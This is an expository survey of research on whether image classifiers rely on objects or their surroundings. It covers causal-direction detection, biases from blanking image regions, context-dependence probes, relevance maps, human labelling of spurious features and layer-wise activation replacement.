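Two things may appear together in photographs because a third causes both. The NCC's training labels covered the two causal directions and unrelated variables, but not hidden common causes. In a preliminary experiment, the team applied the NCC to the scores of pairs of categories, and the strongest results included "dining table causes bottle" and "bus causes car". The first fits the researchers' definition, since a bottle would not stay in place without the table under it. The second is harder to defend, because removing the bus would leave the cars where they are. A busy road more plausibly explains why both are present.

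Stienstra simulated 500 pairs in which one variable caused the other and 500 in which a hidden variable caused both. The compression method identified the direction in 88.6% of the direct pairs, but its results on the others were split almost evenly between the two directions. Its scores were also much weaker on those pairs, a partial sign that neither variable caused the other. SLOPE's confidence was no lower on those pairs than on the direct ones.

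Direction finders can be trained to recognise common causes. *From Dependence to Causation* (Lopez-Paz, 2016), a thesis that includes the image experiment, reports a classifier that distinguished direct causation from a hidden common cause with 80% accuracy. *FoundCause* (Blöbaum, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) presents a network that estimates the probability of a hidden common cause separately from the probability of a causal link.

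The selection of photographs can also create misleading relations. Mooij and colleagues give the example of a mechanic who sees only cars that won't start. Among these cars, those with a charged battery are more likely to have a broken starter, although neither part affects the other. The COCO images in the experiment all contain at least one of 20 categories, so a photograph without any of the first 19 must contain the twentieth. People also tend to photograph scenes that interest them. *Discovering Causal Signals in Images* acknowledges that the team had no control over common causes or selection effects in its images.

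### Editing pixels and changing a scene

In research on causation, an intervention changes one part of a system from outside and leaves the rest to respond. If someone removed a bridge from a real scene, that would be an intervention, and a car on the bridge would fall. Blacking out the bridge in a photograph doesn't intervene on the scene, because the car stays where it was.

Blacking out pixels does, however, intervene on the network's input. If blacking out a car lowers an activation from 4 to 1, the edit caused the drop. Object and context scores therefore provide direct evidence about how pixels affect features, but not about how objects in the world affect one another. In the 2016 experiment, all the evidence about causes in the scene came from the NCC.

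Measuring an effect in the scene would require something like photographing the same street with and without a parked car. Such an experiment is rarely practical for a road or a bridge.

The experiment also did not test whether anticausal features make a classifier more reliable, since the researchers did not build a classifier from these features or test one on unfamiliar backgrounds. They suggest that the features may help to detect objects regardless of context. Lopez-Paz's thesis gives the example of a system looking for a driver to rescue, which should recognise a car sinking in the ocean despite the unusual surroundings. Lopez-Paz also draws a more cautious conclusion in the thesis, writing that the experiments "indicate the existence" of causal signals, whereas in the paper the researchers consider their hypothesis established "with high certainty".

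### Later studies

Later studies have built on the experiment's ideas without repeating its comparison of object scores. Rojas-Carulla, Baroni and Lopez-Paz (2017), in *Causal Discovery Using Proxy Variables*, tested a similar approach on cases with known answers. They compared brightness values from matching patches of photographs and copies that an algorithm had redrawn in an artistic style. A method for inferring causal direction based on additive noise identified the original in 80% of cases. The same approach put eight shuffled frames from a video of ink mixing with water into the correct order.

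Rojas-Carulla and colleagues also tested pairs of words such as "virus" and "death", whose causal direction people had judged. A method that used only the shape of each scatterplot was right for 75% of the pairs, compared with 59% for the best simple baseline. An ordinary classifier that could use each point as a separate clue was right for 85%, but they suspect this result came from biases in the dataset unrelated to causation. They point out that changing one of the measured quantities would not change the other, even if one of the original objects causes the other. For example, editing the brightness values taken from a photograph does not alter those already taken from its stylised copy.

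*Exploiting Causality Signals in Medical Images* (2023) applies the idea of causal signals to medical scans but replaces the NCC with conditional probabilities. It estimates how likely one feature is to appear when another is present, and treats a difference between the two directions as a weak sign of causation. But this difference also appears whenever a rarer feature occurs only alongside a more common one, whatever the causal relation between them. For example, if 20 images out of 100 show a car with visible wheels, another 20 show bicycles but no car, and the rest show no wheels, then every car image has wheels but only half the images with wheels have a car.

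## How the blank area itself changes what is measured

The object and context scores are calculated as if the whole difference in response between a photograph and its blanked copy came from removing the original content. But a convolutional network cannot skip the blanked pixels, and its filters process grey pixels in the same way as any others. When a researcher blanks out a car, the network receives a picture of a street with a flat grey rectangle in it, and few photographs in its training set look like that.

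Blanking therefore takes away the car and adds a rectangle. Let $f^n$ be a feature's activation on a version of the photograph in which ordinary street fills the space where the car was. The change that the object score records is then a sum of two parts:

$$f - f^c = (f - f^n) + (f^n - f^c).$$

The first bracket is the effect of the car, and the second is the effect of having a blank in place of the street behind it. In the first photograph of the earlier example, the wheel feature fell from 4 to 1. If it would have been 2 on the empty street, the car accounts for two thirds of the fall and the blank rectangle for the rest. The second bracket can also have the opposite sign, which makes the car's effect look smaller than it is.

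### Fill colours and hard edges

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) introduced the term missingness bias for errors that come from the erased region itself. They divided each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. As they blacked out more patches, a ResNet-50 increasingly predicted a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. With a quarter of the patches black, most of its predictions had little to do with the photograph. Many predictions changed even when the researchers erased the least relevant patches first.

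Filling the blank area with the dataset's average colour, a random colour for each image or a random colour for each pixel gave results similar to black, so black itself was not the cause of the bias. The average-colour result matters most here because the zeros in the 2016 experiment appear to have represented that colour. A heavy blur reduced the bias, but Jain and colleagues could still roughly recognise the contents of fully blurred images. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, nevertheless recommends blurring and inpainting (filling the gap with generated scenery) over a fixed colour, and warns that a fixed colour does not necessarily remove information.

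*Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2022) compares black and grey fills with layer masking, a method it introduces. The grey is also the ImageNet average. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50, averaged from no patches erased to all patches erased.

| Method | Random patches first | Most relevant first | Least relevant first |
|---|---|---|---|
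| Black fill | 0.181 | 0.340 | 0.582 |
| Grey fill | 0.240 | 0.374 | 0.621 |
| Layer masking | 0.577 | 0.484 | 0.703 |

With black or grey fill, erasing random patches did more damage than erasing the most relevant ones first. Loss of content cannot explain this result, and the researchers attribute it to the pattern of the erased patches. Random patches leave scattered squares that look like a crossword, whereas the most relevant patches tend to lie together and leave a single hole. Object and context scores use one or a few large boxes, so this effect should distort them less. Jain and colleagues likewise found a weaker bias with very large patches.

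Layer masking keeps the erased region out of the computation at every layer. Before each convolution, it fills a narrow strip along the border of the hole with averages of the neighbouring visible values, which avoids a sudden jump in values there. Using these averages instead of zeros in the strip raised accuracy from 0.450 to 0.560, averaged over several ways of dividing up and erasing the image. Grey fill gave 0.440. Balasubramanian and Feizi also found unusually high activations along the edge of an erased square early in the network, probably because many early filters respond to edges.

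A fill that disturbs one network may hardly affect another. Some training recipes erase random rectangles and fill them with grey to make networks more robust. An EfficientNet trained this way had an average accuracy of 0.661 when random patches were erased and filled with grey, but 0.252 when they were filled with black. Comparing this network's context scores with those of an ordinary ResNet-50, using grey fill for both, would partly measure the difference in training. Retraining the ResNet-50 on erased images reduces the problem, as Jain and colleagues showed, but the scores would then describe the retrained network rather than the original.

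### Silhouettes, boxes and erased area

An outline mask removes an object's pixels but leaves a hole of the same shape. A classifier can still recognize sunglasses from the shape of the hole, especially if the fill is black.

Balasubramanian and Feizi tested whether networks use the silhouette of the blank area by erasing objects from correctly classified photographs. They used either a mask matching the object's outline or the same mask cut into quarters, with each quarter moved to the opposite corner. The rearranged mask erased the same amount of area but didn't preserve the object's shape. Black and grey fills gave higher average accuracy than layer masking when the outline was intact, and lower average accuracy when it was rearranged. Both differences are consistent with a network that uses the silhouette. The rearranged mask is an imperfect control because it can leave parts of the object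 visible, but this affects all three methods equally.

The silhouette and the colour can also combine to suggest the wrong class. When the erased area was filled with black, the network often mistook a prairie grouse for a black grouse, and a bee-eater for a kite or a vulture. Such errors would make the surroundings seem less informative than they are. When the hole suggests the correct class, as with sunglasses, a researcher would wrongly conclude that the surroundings identify the object.

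A box reveals much less about an object's shape, although its proportions still distinguish a giraffe from a bus. But it also encloses some background, which, as noted earlier, raises a grass feature's object score for "cow". The enclosed background also lowers the feature's context score, because the grass inside the box stays visible when everything outside it is blank. Both errors make a background feature look more like an object feature.

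Blank cells directly change the average over the feature map, as the earlier example with 10 and 39 cells showed, and a larger blank area also makes the image less familiar to the classifier. If an object covers a fifth of the picture, the context-only image is one fifth blank and the object-only image is four fifths blank, so the context score is likely to include more of the disturbance caused by the blank area. For a train that fills the frame, the object score includes more of it.

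Layer masking corrects the direct effect by averaging only over cells with visible content, which changes what the scores measure. For example, a feature with the value 2 in every visible cell would keep an average of 2 whichever part disappeared, so both of its scores would be zero.

### Erasing patches in a transformer

A vision transformer processes an image as a set of patches, so a researcher can leave some out without choosing what to put in their place. Jain and colleagues did this with a small vision transformer, which mostly kept its original predictions or switched to related classes. Blacking out patches in the same network caused less bias than in a ResNet-50, but more than leaving them out. The remaining patches keep their position codes, so in principle the network can still infer the shape of the gap. Only whole patches can be left out, so removing an object also removes some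 of the background around it.

Blank patches can also bias transformers. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) tested a transformer on brain scans. The model correctly detected a tumour in a complete scan, but changed its answer to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant patches and left the tumour visible. Across many scans, predictions shifted towards "healthy" even when the researchers kept the central patches, where tumours were most likely to be. The bias depended strongly on the fraction of the image they blacked out.

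They reduced it by adding a linear step, $Wz + b$, after the class scores $z$, and choosing $W$ and $b$ so that predictions on erased images matched those on complete ones. This works well for a general shift towards one class, but it cannot repair object and context scores, which use features computed before this step. It would also be risky when measuring context reliance, because a correction fitted to context-only images would learn to restore the missing object's class wherever the surroundings indicated it, cancelling part of the effect being measured.

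### The Keyhole Aperture Probe

*Object-Only Is Not Context-Free* (Meivar and Avidan, 2026) separates the pixels a network receives from the grid cells the researcher reads. Its method, the Keyhole Aperture Probe, fills everything outside an object's outline with grey, then widens the visible area by 5, 10, 15, 30 and 50 pixels before showing the whole photograph. At every step, it averages the features only over the original outline, so grey cells never enter the average. If the result changes, the cells over the object must have taken in information from outside it.

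They measured the consequences with image retrieval. For each of about 3,200 objects in COCO photographs, they searched a database of about 845,000 other objects for the one with the most similar features, and counted the search as correct if both objects belonged to the same category. The database always used complete photographs. The share of accuracy retained is the accuracy with only the object visible divided by the accuracy with the full image.

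| Backbone | Training | Object only | Full image | Retained | Retained, smallest third of objects | Retained, largest third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-G | Images without labels | 59.3% | 88.2% | 67% | 30% | 98% |
| ConvNeXt-L | Class labels | 45.0% | 68.2% | 66% | 24% | 92% |
| DINOv3-L | Images without labels | 47.8% | 79.8% | 60% | 20% | 93% |
| ViT-L | Class labels | 44.2% | 75.1% | 59% | 22% | 90% |
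| MAE ViT-L | Reconstructing hidden patches | 13.7% | 24.1% | 57% | 33% | 72% |
| SigLIP2-512 | Images and text | 47.1% | 85.8% | 55% | 20% | 88% |
| SigLIP2-L | Images and text | 40.7% | 81.2% | 50% | 18% | 84% |
| EVA-02-CLIP | Images and text | 37.0% | 76.7% | 48% | 15% | 81% |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | Images without labels | 18.0% | 56.0% | 32% | 18% | 47% |
| EVA-02-MIM | Reconstructing hidden patches | 18.5% | 66.3% | 28% | 4% | 54% |

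Removing the context lowered the accuracy of all ten backbones and broke between 4 and 52 times as many searches as it fixed. Without its surroundings, a bench matched an aeroplane, and a frisbee matched a cake. The loss does not require self-attention, since ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional network, also lost accuracy. It retained 7 percentage points more accuracy than ViT-L, and a smaller pair of models with the same image size and training data showed a similar gap, but ConvNeXt is the only convolutional design in the comparison.

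The ratio makes weak backbones look better than they are. MAE ViT-L retains 57%, close to ViT-L's 59%, but finds the right category less than a quarter of the time even with the full image. Meivar and Avidan therefore recommend reading the ratio alongside the full-image accuracy.

Object size made a larger difference than the choice of backbone. On average, the backbones retained 20% of their accuracy for the smallest third of objects and 80% for the largest. Small objects show less detail, so the surroundings may help identify them. They also leave more of the image grey and occupy fewer grid cells. The probe does not separate these causes, but the two SigLIP2 versions differ only in resolution, and the one with the finer grid retained 5 points more.

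Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, traced how object and background mix inside the network, without blanking any part of the image. They paired Waterbirds images showing the same bird on different backgrounds, then replaced one image's internal values at the background's grid positions with those from the other image. In the early layers, this reversed most of the background's effect on the prediction. In most pairs, the replacement stopped working in later layers, typically about 61% of the way through a ResNet-50 and 57% of the way through a vision transformer. By then, values elsewhere in the network carried enough of the background's influence to maintain the prediction. Wang and Lu kept only pairs in which the background clearly affected the prediction, so the experiment does not measure how often backgrounds have that effect.

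### Blank surroundings as a kind of background

A grey surround resembles some real backgrounds, such as an overcast sky. In the failed searches, Meivar and Avidan found that objects on grey often matched objects photographed against plain backgrounds. About a third of the wrong matches were kites, which usually appear against the sky. For DINOv2-G, Meivar and Avidan also compared each failed object's features with the average features of three groups. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction.

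| Comparison group | Full image | Object only |
|---|---|---|
| Same category | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| Objects on plain backgrounds | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Objects on cluttered backgrounds | 0.40 | 0.28 |

Similarity to the plain group fell from 0.40 to 0.31. It still ended up highest because similarity to the object's own category fell much further. Meivar and Avidan describe this as a drift towards plain backgrounds, but only the relative order supports that description.

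They then repeated the probe with other fills, and the order of the ten backbones stayed nearly the same. Its rank correlation with the grey-fill order was 0.97 for zeros, 0.94 for blur and 0.92 for shuffled background pixels. Zero means black here, because they filled the pixels before normalising the image. Softening the edge of the mask did not change the order. The exact position of the edge also mattered little. With a ring of 5 pixels of real background around each object, 984 searches failed, compared with 987 without it.

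The percentages retained were less stable than the order of the backbones. DINOv2-G retained 67% with grey fill and 76% with blur, but only 63% with shuffled pixels, which keep the background's colours but not its layout. The gain from blurring therefore came from scenery that was still recognisable to the network. The order of ten backbones, each averaged over thousands of searches, is also easier to preserve than the order of 512 features within one backbone. Jain and colleagues found much less stability at a finer scale. They used eight fill colours with LIME, which estimates the importance of each image region by erasing random sets of regions. For a ResNet-50, the regions LIME ranked highest agreed between colours hardly better than randomly chosen regions would.

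To avoid a synthetic fill, Meivar and Avidan pasted objects from INSTRE, a collection for finding the same object in different photographs, into random COCO scenes. Every backbone again lost accuracy, retaining between 60% and 94% of its original level. For eight of the ten backbones, the real scenes reduced accuracy at least as much as grey did, so the unfamiliarity of grey pixels cannot fully explain the loss. But a random scene does not remove context either, since it may contain other objects that compete with the pasted one.

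### Reducing the dependence with an adapter

Meivar and Avidan also trained a small adapter, a set of extra weights less than 0.4% the size of the backbone, on 25,000 COCO images. For each image, they gave the unchanged backbone a wide view around an object and the adapted backbone a narrow view. Training pulled the narrow-view features towards the wide-view features and away from those of other images. They varied the fill between grey, zeros, blur and noise so that the adapter would not learn to handle just one.

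The share of accuracy retained rose from 60.2% to 64.1% for ViT-L, from 46.0% to 50.5% for SigLIP2-L, and from 27.8% to 43.6% for EVA-02-MIM. Part of this gain may come from training on images with blank regions, as in the retraining experiment by Jain and colleagues. Such training cannot directly explain why mean average precision, a measure of how highly the correct images rank, also rose by 3.6 to 11.9 points on complete INSTRE photographs.

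Ordinary additional training does not explain it either. A control adapter trained on the same images, but with random crops, flips and colour changes instead of wide and narrow views, lowered SigLIP2-L's result on INSTRE from 81.8 to 62.6, whereas the original adapter raised it to 86.2.

These results do not show that the lost context was spurious. A small grey shape may be recognisable as a computer mouse only because it lies next to a keyboard, in which case the keyboard is sound evidence. Meivar and Avidan acknowledge that part of the loss in their category searches comes from removing such useful information. The INSTRE results are more relevant to spurious cues, because the aim there is to find the same object in a different scene.

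### A spider's web and a solid mask

Karjauv's method applies the final layer to every grid cell, which can show where a blank changes the evidence for a class. Blanking out the background barely changed the share of cells inside the object's box with the correct class, which went from 33.7% to 33.5% in a ResNet-50 and from 75.2% to 76.0% in Swin. This may be consistent with the large losses in the Keyhole Aperture Probe, because ImageNet photographs usually show a large object near the centre, and the probe's losses were small for large objects. The boxes also leave some background visible.

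Blanking the object had much more effect on the cells outside the box, both in the transformers described earlier and in two convolutional networks. The share of images with the correct class in at least one background cell fell from 55% to 25% in EfficientNet and from 55% to 35% in ConvNeXt. In a few classes, blanking the object removed almost none of the background evidence. With the ball blanked out, Swin still detected "basketball" somewhere in the background of 96% of basketball photographs, probably because of the players and the court.

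In other classes, blanking the object increased the evidence for it. A ResNet-50 found the correct class in the background of 33% of images of the jacamar, a tropical bird, before blanking and 72% after. For the garden spider, the share rose from 33% to 67%. The spider result may be because the network associates webs with spiders, but labels a web "garden spider" only when no visible spider provides stronger evidence.

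Karjauv checked this explanation on one photograph of a spider on a web. In the original, the ResNet-50 labelled the spider "garden spider" and the surrounding patches "spider web". When Karjauv covered the spider with a solid mask, the labels of several web patches changed to "garden spider". Karjauv then used an image generator to remove the spider and fill in the web behind it, and the model again labelled the patches "spider web". Covering the same area of this spider-free image changed several patches back to "garden spider", whatever the colour of the mask.

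The last two images contain the same web and no spider, so the mask must have caused the change. We do not know why it favoured the class of the missing animal. The web patches next to the mask have receptive fields that include its edge, but that alone does not explain why they changed to "garden spider" rather than another class. We also cannot tell from one photograph how much of the increase across all garden spider images has the same cause. But the example shows that a context-only image can produce evidence for an object when the natural surroundings would not.

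### Controls for the object and context scores

Lopez Paz and co-authors used boxes and a single fill, so their object scores may partly reflect sensitivity to blank rectangles. A general sensitivity to blanks would probably also raise the context scores, where the blank is often larger, but they found no consistent difference in those scores. General sensitivity is therefore a less likely explanation for their result in all 20 categories, though the features could still respond specifically to blanks in the middle of a scene.

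The simplest check would be to repeat the measurement with several fills. Average colour, black, blur and shuffled pixels make a useful set, because the difference between the last two indicates how much information about the surroundings remains after blurring. If a feature ranks near the top with black fill and near the middle with the others, its score reflects its response to black regions more than to the object. Flat colours all create hard edges, so at least one version should have a softened border.

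COCO provides both outlines and boxes, so both kinds of score can be computed from the same photographs. If a grass feature has an object score for "cow" of 0.30 with boxes and 0.05 with outlines, it is probably responding to the grass inside the box. If the score is higher with outlines, the silhouette may be the cause.

Blanking an equal area elsewhere in the image can show how much of a change comes from blanking any region of that size. For the object score, a researcher can move the object's box or outline to a random place in the background and blank that area instead. If blanking the car changes a feature by 3 and blanking an equal area of street changes it by 2.5, the object score alone greatly overstates the feature's connection with cars. The erased area should stay in one piece because scattered patches create a pattern of their own, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning* points out.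 This control is impossible when the object fills most of the frame.

Using a natural replacement background comes closest to measuring $f - f^n$, the effect of the object without the blank. *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk* (2018) widens the object's outline slightly, erases everything inside it, and uses an inpainting network to fill the gap with plausible texture. The wider outline helps to remove traces of the object along its edge. The result needs checking because an inpainting network may put back what the researcher removed. Balasubramanian and Feizi give the example of a dog's snout, which is the most likely thing for a network to draw in the middle of a dog's face. For the context score, the equivalent is to paste the object into several real scenes and average the changes, so that no single new background determines the result.

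## Where features fire, how people label them and what replacing them shows

Researchers can also judge whether a feature responds to an object or to its surroundings by looking at where in the image it is active, asking people what it responds to, or replacing the network's internal values over the background with values from another image. These methods mostly avoid the blank areas that distort object and context scores, but their results for the same feature can differ from the scores and from each other.

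### Relevance inside and outside the box

The simplest way to locate a feature is to find the grid cells with the highest activation. Layer-wise relevance propagation traces a class score back to the pixels. It divides the score among the units in the layer below in proportion to what each contributed, then divides each unit's share, called its relevance, in the same way until it reaches the image. If a unit's value of 6 is the sum of 4 from one input and 2 from another, the first input gets two thirds of the unit's relevance and the second one third. In the basic form of the method, the relevance values $R_p$ of all the pixels add up to the class score.

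Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, used these values to compare an object with its surroundings. Their outside-to-inside relevance ratio is

$$\mu = \frac{\bar R_{\text{out}}}{\bar R_{\text{in}}} ,$$

where $\bar R_{\text{in}}$ is the average relevance of the pixels inside the object's bounding box and $\bar R_{\text{out}}$ is the average for those outside it. A high ratio indicates that the classifier uses a lot of context. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, use the same formula but include only pixels with positive relevance.

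That small change can reverse the result. Suppose a box covers 10,000 of an image's 50,000 pixels. Inside it, 2,000 pixels have a relevance of 1. Outside it, 100 pixels have a relevance of 5, and all other pixels have none. Averaging over all pixels gives 0.0125 outside and 0.2 inside, an outside-to-inside ratio of about 0.06. Averaging over only the positive pixels gives 5 outside and 1 inside, a ratio of 5, although only a fifth of the total relevance lies outside the box. The 2019 version is good at detecting small, intense cues, but a high value does not mean that most of the evidence comes from the surroundings.

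Both teams compared a deep convolutional network with a Fisher vector model on the twenty Pascal VOC categories. The Fisher vector model uses an older method that summarises the texture of many small patches and passes the summary to a linear classifier. Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks images with the object above those without it. For "boat", it was fairly similar, at 77% for the deep network and 71% for the Fisher vector model. But the deep network's relevance lay mostly on the boats, while the Fisher vector model's lay mostly on the water below them. When Lapuschkin and colleagues tested a photograph of a shipwreck on land, the Fisher vector model labelled it "aeroplane".

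For "horse", the two models were almost equal, at 82% and 80%. The relevance maps showed that the Fisher vector model relied on a copyright tag, which appeared near the bottom of about a fifth of the horse photographs. When the researchers removed the tag from a photograph, the model no longer detected the horse. When they added it to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the model detected a horse. Removing the tag hardly affected the deep network.

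These edits are stronger evidence than the maps because the researchers changed the cue and saw the answer change. The maps still helped find a cue that nobody had thought to test. A later analysis that grouped similar maps also showed that the deep network recognised some aeroplanes partly by the strips of plain blue that the researchers had added to make the photographs square.

In most categories the deep network had a much lower relevance ratio than the Fisher vector model. The exceptions included chairs, dining tables and sofas, which often appear in the same photographs. A network that has learned all three categories may use a sofa, which lies outside the chair's box, as evidence for the chair.

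The ratio requires a box around a visible object, but people may not be able to see the cue in a medical scan. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) instead ranks image regions by their relevance across a dataset. It compares the rankings from the tested model, a model trained on balanced data, and a model trained to predict the suspected shortcut, such as a patient characteristic. If the tested model's ranking is similar to the shortcut predictor's but the balanced model's is not, the tested model probably relies on the shortcut.

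### Features that fire away from their cause

Relevance can also explain the activation of a single feature instead of a class score. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, did this for the vision transformer in CLIP. Their features come from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each patch's list of numbers as a much longer list in which most entries are zero. Its training minimises

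$$\|h - \hat{h}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1 ,$$

where $h$ is the original list, $z$ the longer one and $\hat h$ the autoencoder's reconstruction of $h$ from $z$. The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second keeps most entries of $z$ at or near zero. Each entry is a feature, and ideally it responds to one recognisable pattern, such as a human face.

Researchers usually interpret such a feature by looking at the patches where it is most active. This can be misleading in a transformer because self-attention moves information between patches. Han, Kim and Kwak found a feature they named "Despair", which is active only when spilled pills and a frowning face appear together. In one image, it was most active on a patch of background floor, but tracing the activation back to the pixels pointed to the pills. Someone who looked only at the most active patch might have concluded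 that the feature detects floors.

They call the set of patches that drive an activation its effective receptive field. Luo and colleagues used the same term for how influence typically falls off with distance, but here it means a map for one activation in one image.

Han and colleagues checked these maps with an insertion test. They started with a blank image and added patches from the original, beginning with those a given method ranked as most important, and measured how much of the feature's activation had returned after each step. Adding patches in order of their effective-receptive-field scores restored the activation much faster than adding the most active patches first. Ordering by these scores was slightly better even for features that were active in the right place.

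The object-only image used for the context score is the step in an insertion test at which exactly the object's patches are visible. Insertion therefore has the same weakness as the object and context scores, because the network has to process a mostly blank image. Comparing the two orderings is more trustworthy than using either curve alone, because both start from the same blank image.

Han and colleagues also inspected the first 100 features of each layer by hand and counted those whose most active patches did not match the effective receptive field. They found few before layer 9, all active only on the class token, which has no position in the image. The share peaked at about 14% in layer 22. Even if these 100 features were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be from 8% to 22%. The researchers also acknowledge that their judgements were subjective. Still, location was a reasonable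 guide for most features, even in the late layers.

Erasure shows which pixels a feature's response depends on, but not where the feature is active. If the pills are the object, the "Despair" feature would count as a context feature by location, because it is active on the floor. But it requires the pills, so blanking them out should greatly reduce its activation and give it a high object score.

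Relevance maps come closer to erasure because they trace an activation back to the pixels, but they divide credit for the activation among those pixels instead of measuring how it changes when some are erased. In the earlier example of a car with a bicycle behind it, either set of wheels is enough to produce the whole activation, so erasing only one set changes nothing, and the object and context scores are both zero. If each set would supply 4 to a unit that can't exceed 4, relevance propagation gives each set half the credit.

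### Asking people what a feature responds to

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, asked people to judge whether features respond to an object or to something else. They used a ResNet-50 trained adversarially, meaning that it learned from images altered slightly to fool it. People recognise the features of such networks more easily than those of ordinary ones.

The network has 2,048 features and ImageNet has 1,000 classes, too many combinations for people to inspect. Singla and Feizi therefore chose the five features that contributed most to each class, according to

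$$\mathrm{IV}_{ij} = \bar{r}_j(i)\, w_{ij} .$$

Here $\bar r_j(i)$ is the average activation of feature $j$ on training images that the network assigns to class $i$, and $w_{ij}$ is the feature's weight for that class. With invented numbers for the class "drake", a male duck, the calculation might look like this:

| Feature | Average activation | Weight for "drake" | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
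| Water | 2.0 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Bird's head | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Foliage | 3.0 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The foliage feature is the most active and the head feature has the largest weight, but the water feature adds the most to the class score. Unlike the object score, a feature's contribution to the class score accounts for the final layer. However, it covers only one class at a time, so the water feature can add a lot to the scores of two kinds of duck without helping to tell them apart.

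Singla and Feizi studied 1,160 pairs of a class and a feature, drawn from 232 classes that included those on which several models were most and least accurate. For each pair, five paid workers saw the five images that activated the feature most, with heatmaps of where it was active. They also saw versions of the images altered to increase the activation, which exaggerates the pattern the feature responds to. In one case, the heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered image showed that the feature responded to the wires.

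The workers then decided whether the pattern was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. If at least three of the five chose a separate object or the background, the researchers classified the feature as spurious for that class, and otherwise as core. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) describes the same procedure.

The workers judged 160 of the 1,160 features spurious, and these came from 93 classes. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five features were spurious. Features ranked fourth and fifth in importance were spurious more often than the top three, so inspecting more features per class would probably have revealed others.

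A label based on five images might not hold for the rest. To check this, Singla and Feizi took, for each spurious feature, the 65 training images of the class (about 5%) that activated it most. They showed new workers the five images with the highest activations and the five with the lowest among these 65. For 152 of the 160 features, most workers agreed that the heatmaps highlighted the same thing in both sets. This supports using the labels for images with strong activations, but it does not test them on the other 95% of the class.

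### Adding noise to the labelled regions

The heatmaps also provided masks for testing other networks. To avoid the problems with blank areas, Singla and Feizi added random noise to the marked regions instead of blacking them out:

$$x + \sigma (z \odot m) .$$

The mask $m$ has values between 0 and 1, $z$ is random noise and $\sigma$ controls its strength. At $\sigma = 0.25$, people can still recognise everything in the image.

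An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 95.4% of the drake images correctly. Adding noise to the region of any one spurious feature, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, compared with at most 4.6 points for any one core feature, such as the bird's head. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise in at least one spurious region lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise in some core region.

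This is good evidence that the network's answer for "drake" is sensitive to the surroundings, but weaker evidence about how much the network depends on water, because the noise disturbs the water without removing it. Fine noise may damage the pattern of ripples more than the shape of a head, which would exaggerate the difference. The masks are also less precise than outlines. They mark where the adversarially trained network's features are active, so they have the same limitation as other evidence based on location.

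On average across all classes, noise in spurious regions reduced the accuracy of four ordinary networks about as much as noise in core regions. The drake result is therefore an extreme case, but even the average suggests that these networks do not rely much more on the object than on its surroundings.

### Labels for all of ImageNet

In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) extended the labels to all 1,000 classes. Of 5,000 class-feature pairs, 630 (12.6%) were spurious, close to the 13.8% in the first study. The spurious pairs covered 357 classes.

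They then tested networks without editing any images. For each class, they ranked the images by the average strength of the class's spurious features,

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal S(c)|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal S(c)} \frac{r_i(x)-\mu_{ic}}{\sigma_{ic}} ,$$

where $\mathcal S(c)$ is the set of spurious features for class $c$, $r_i(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$ on image $x$, and $\mu_{ic}$ and $\sigma_{ic}$ are the mean and standard deviation of that feature over the class. Adding a constant to a feature does not affect this measure, so it avoids the problem with the choice of zero that affects object and context scores.

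For each class, Wang and colleagues compared accuracy on the ten validation images with the strongest cues and the ten with the weakest. All 89 models were less accurate when the cues were weak, by about 10 to 30 percentage points on average. The models tended to have large gaps in the same classes, with an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models. Wang and colleagues conclude that the training data matter more than the training method.

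Natural photographs avoid the problems of noise and blank areas, but the two groups can differ in more than the cue. An otter on land may also be farther from the camera or in an unusual pose. The gaps are therefore best read as the combined effect of the missing cue and whatever tends to change with it.

In 15.7% of the classes, the models were more accurate when the cue was weak. The clearest example is "car wheel", for which the body of the car counts as a spurious feature. Accuracy was 54 points lower on images where the car was prominent, presumably because the models often labelled them as cars. Of the spurious features, 63.8% were core features for another class. A label such as "context feature" therefore applies to a feature paired with a class, as object and context scores do.

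The labels also miss many cues. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) searched for cues in weighted combinations of features instead of single ones. It found spurious cues in 100 ImageNet classes, and Salient ImageNet lists none for 46 of them. The missing cues included eucalyptus and other plants for "koala", twigs for "indigo bunting" and forest for "mountain bike". The lack of a labelled spurious feature for a class is therefore not evidence that a network recognises the class by the object alone.

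### Replacing the background layer by layer

In the replacement experiment described earlier, Wang and Lu ran the network once on an image $x$ and once on a version $x'$ without the cue. For Waterbirds, $x'$ shows the same bird on the opposite kind of background. At each layer $l$, they combined the values from the two runs:

$$\tilde h_l = (1 - M_l) \odot h_l + M_l \odot h'_l .$$

The mask $M_l$ marks the grid positions that correspond to the cue, and $h_l$ and $h'_l$ are the network's values for $x$ and $x'$. The rest of the network then continues from $\tilde h_l$. If $z_c$ is the score of the class that the network originally chose, the share of the cue's effect that the replacement undoes is

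$$W_l = \frac{z_c(x) - z_c(\tilde h_l)}{z_c(x) - z_c(x')} ,$$

which Wang and Lu call withdrawability. Suppose that the score for "waterbird" is 8 on a lake and 3 in a forest. If replacing the lake's values in an early layer lowers the score to 3.5, withdrawability is 4.5/5, or 0.9. If the same replacement in a later layer lowers it only to 7.5, withdrawability is 0.1, and the lake's influence must reach the prediction by another route.

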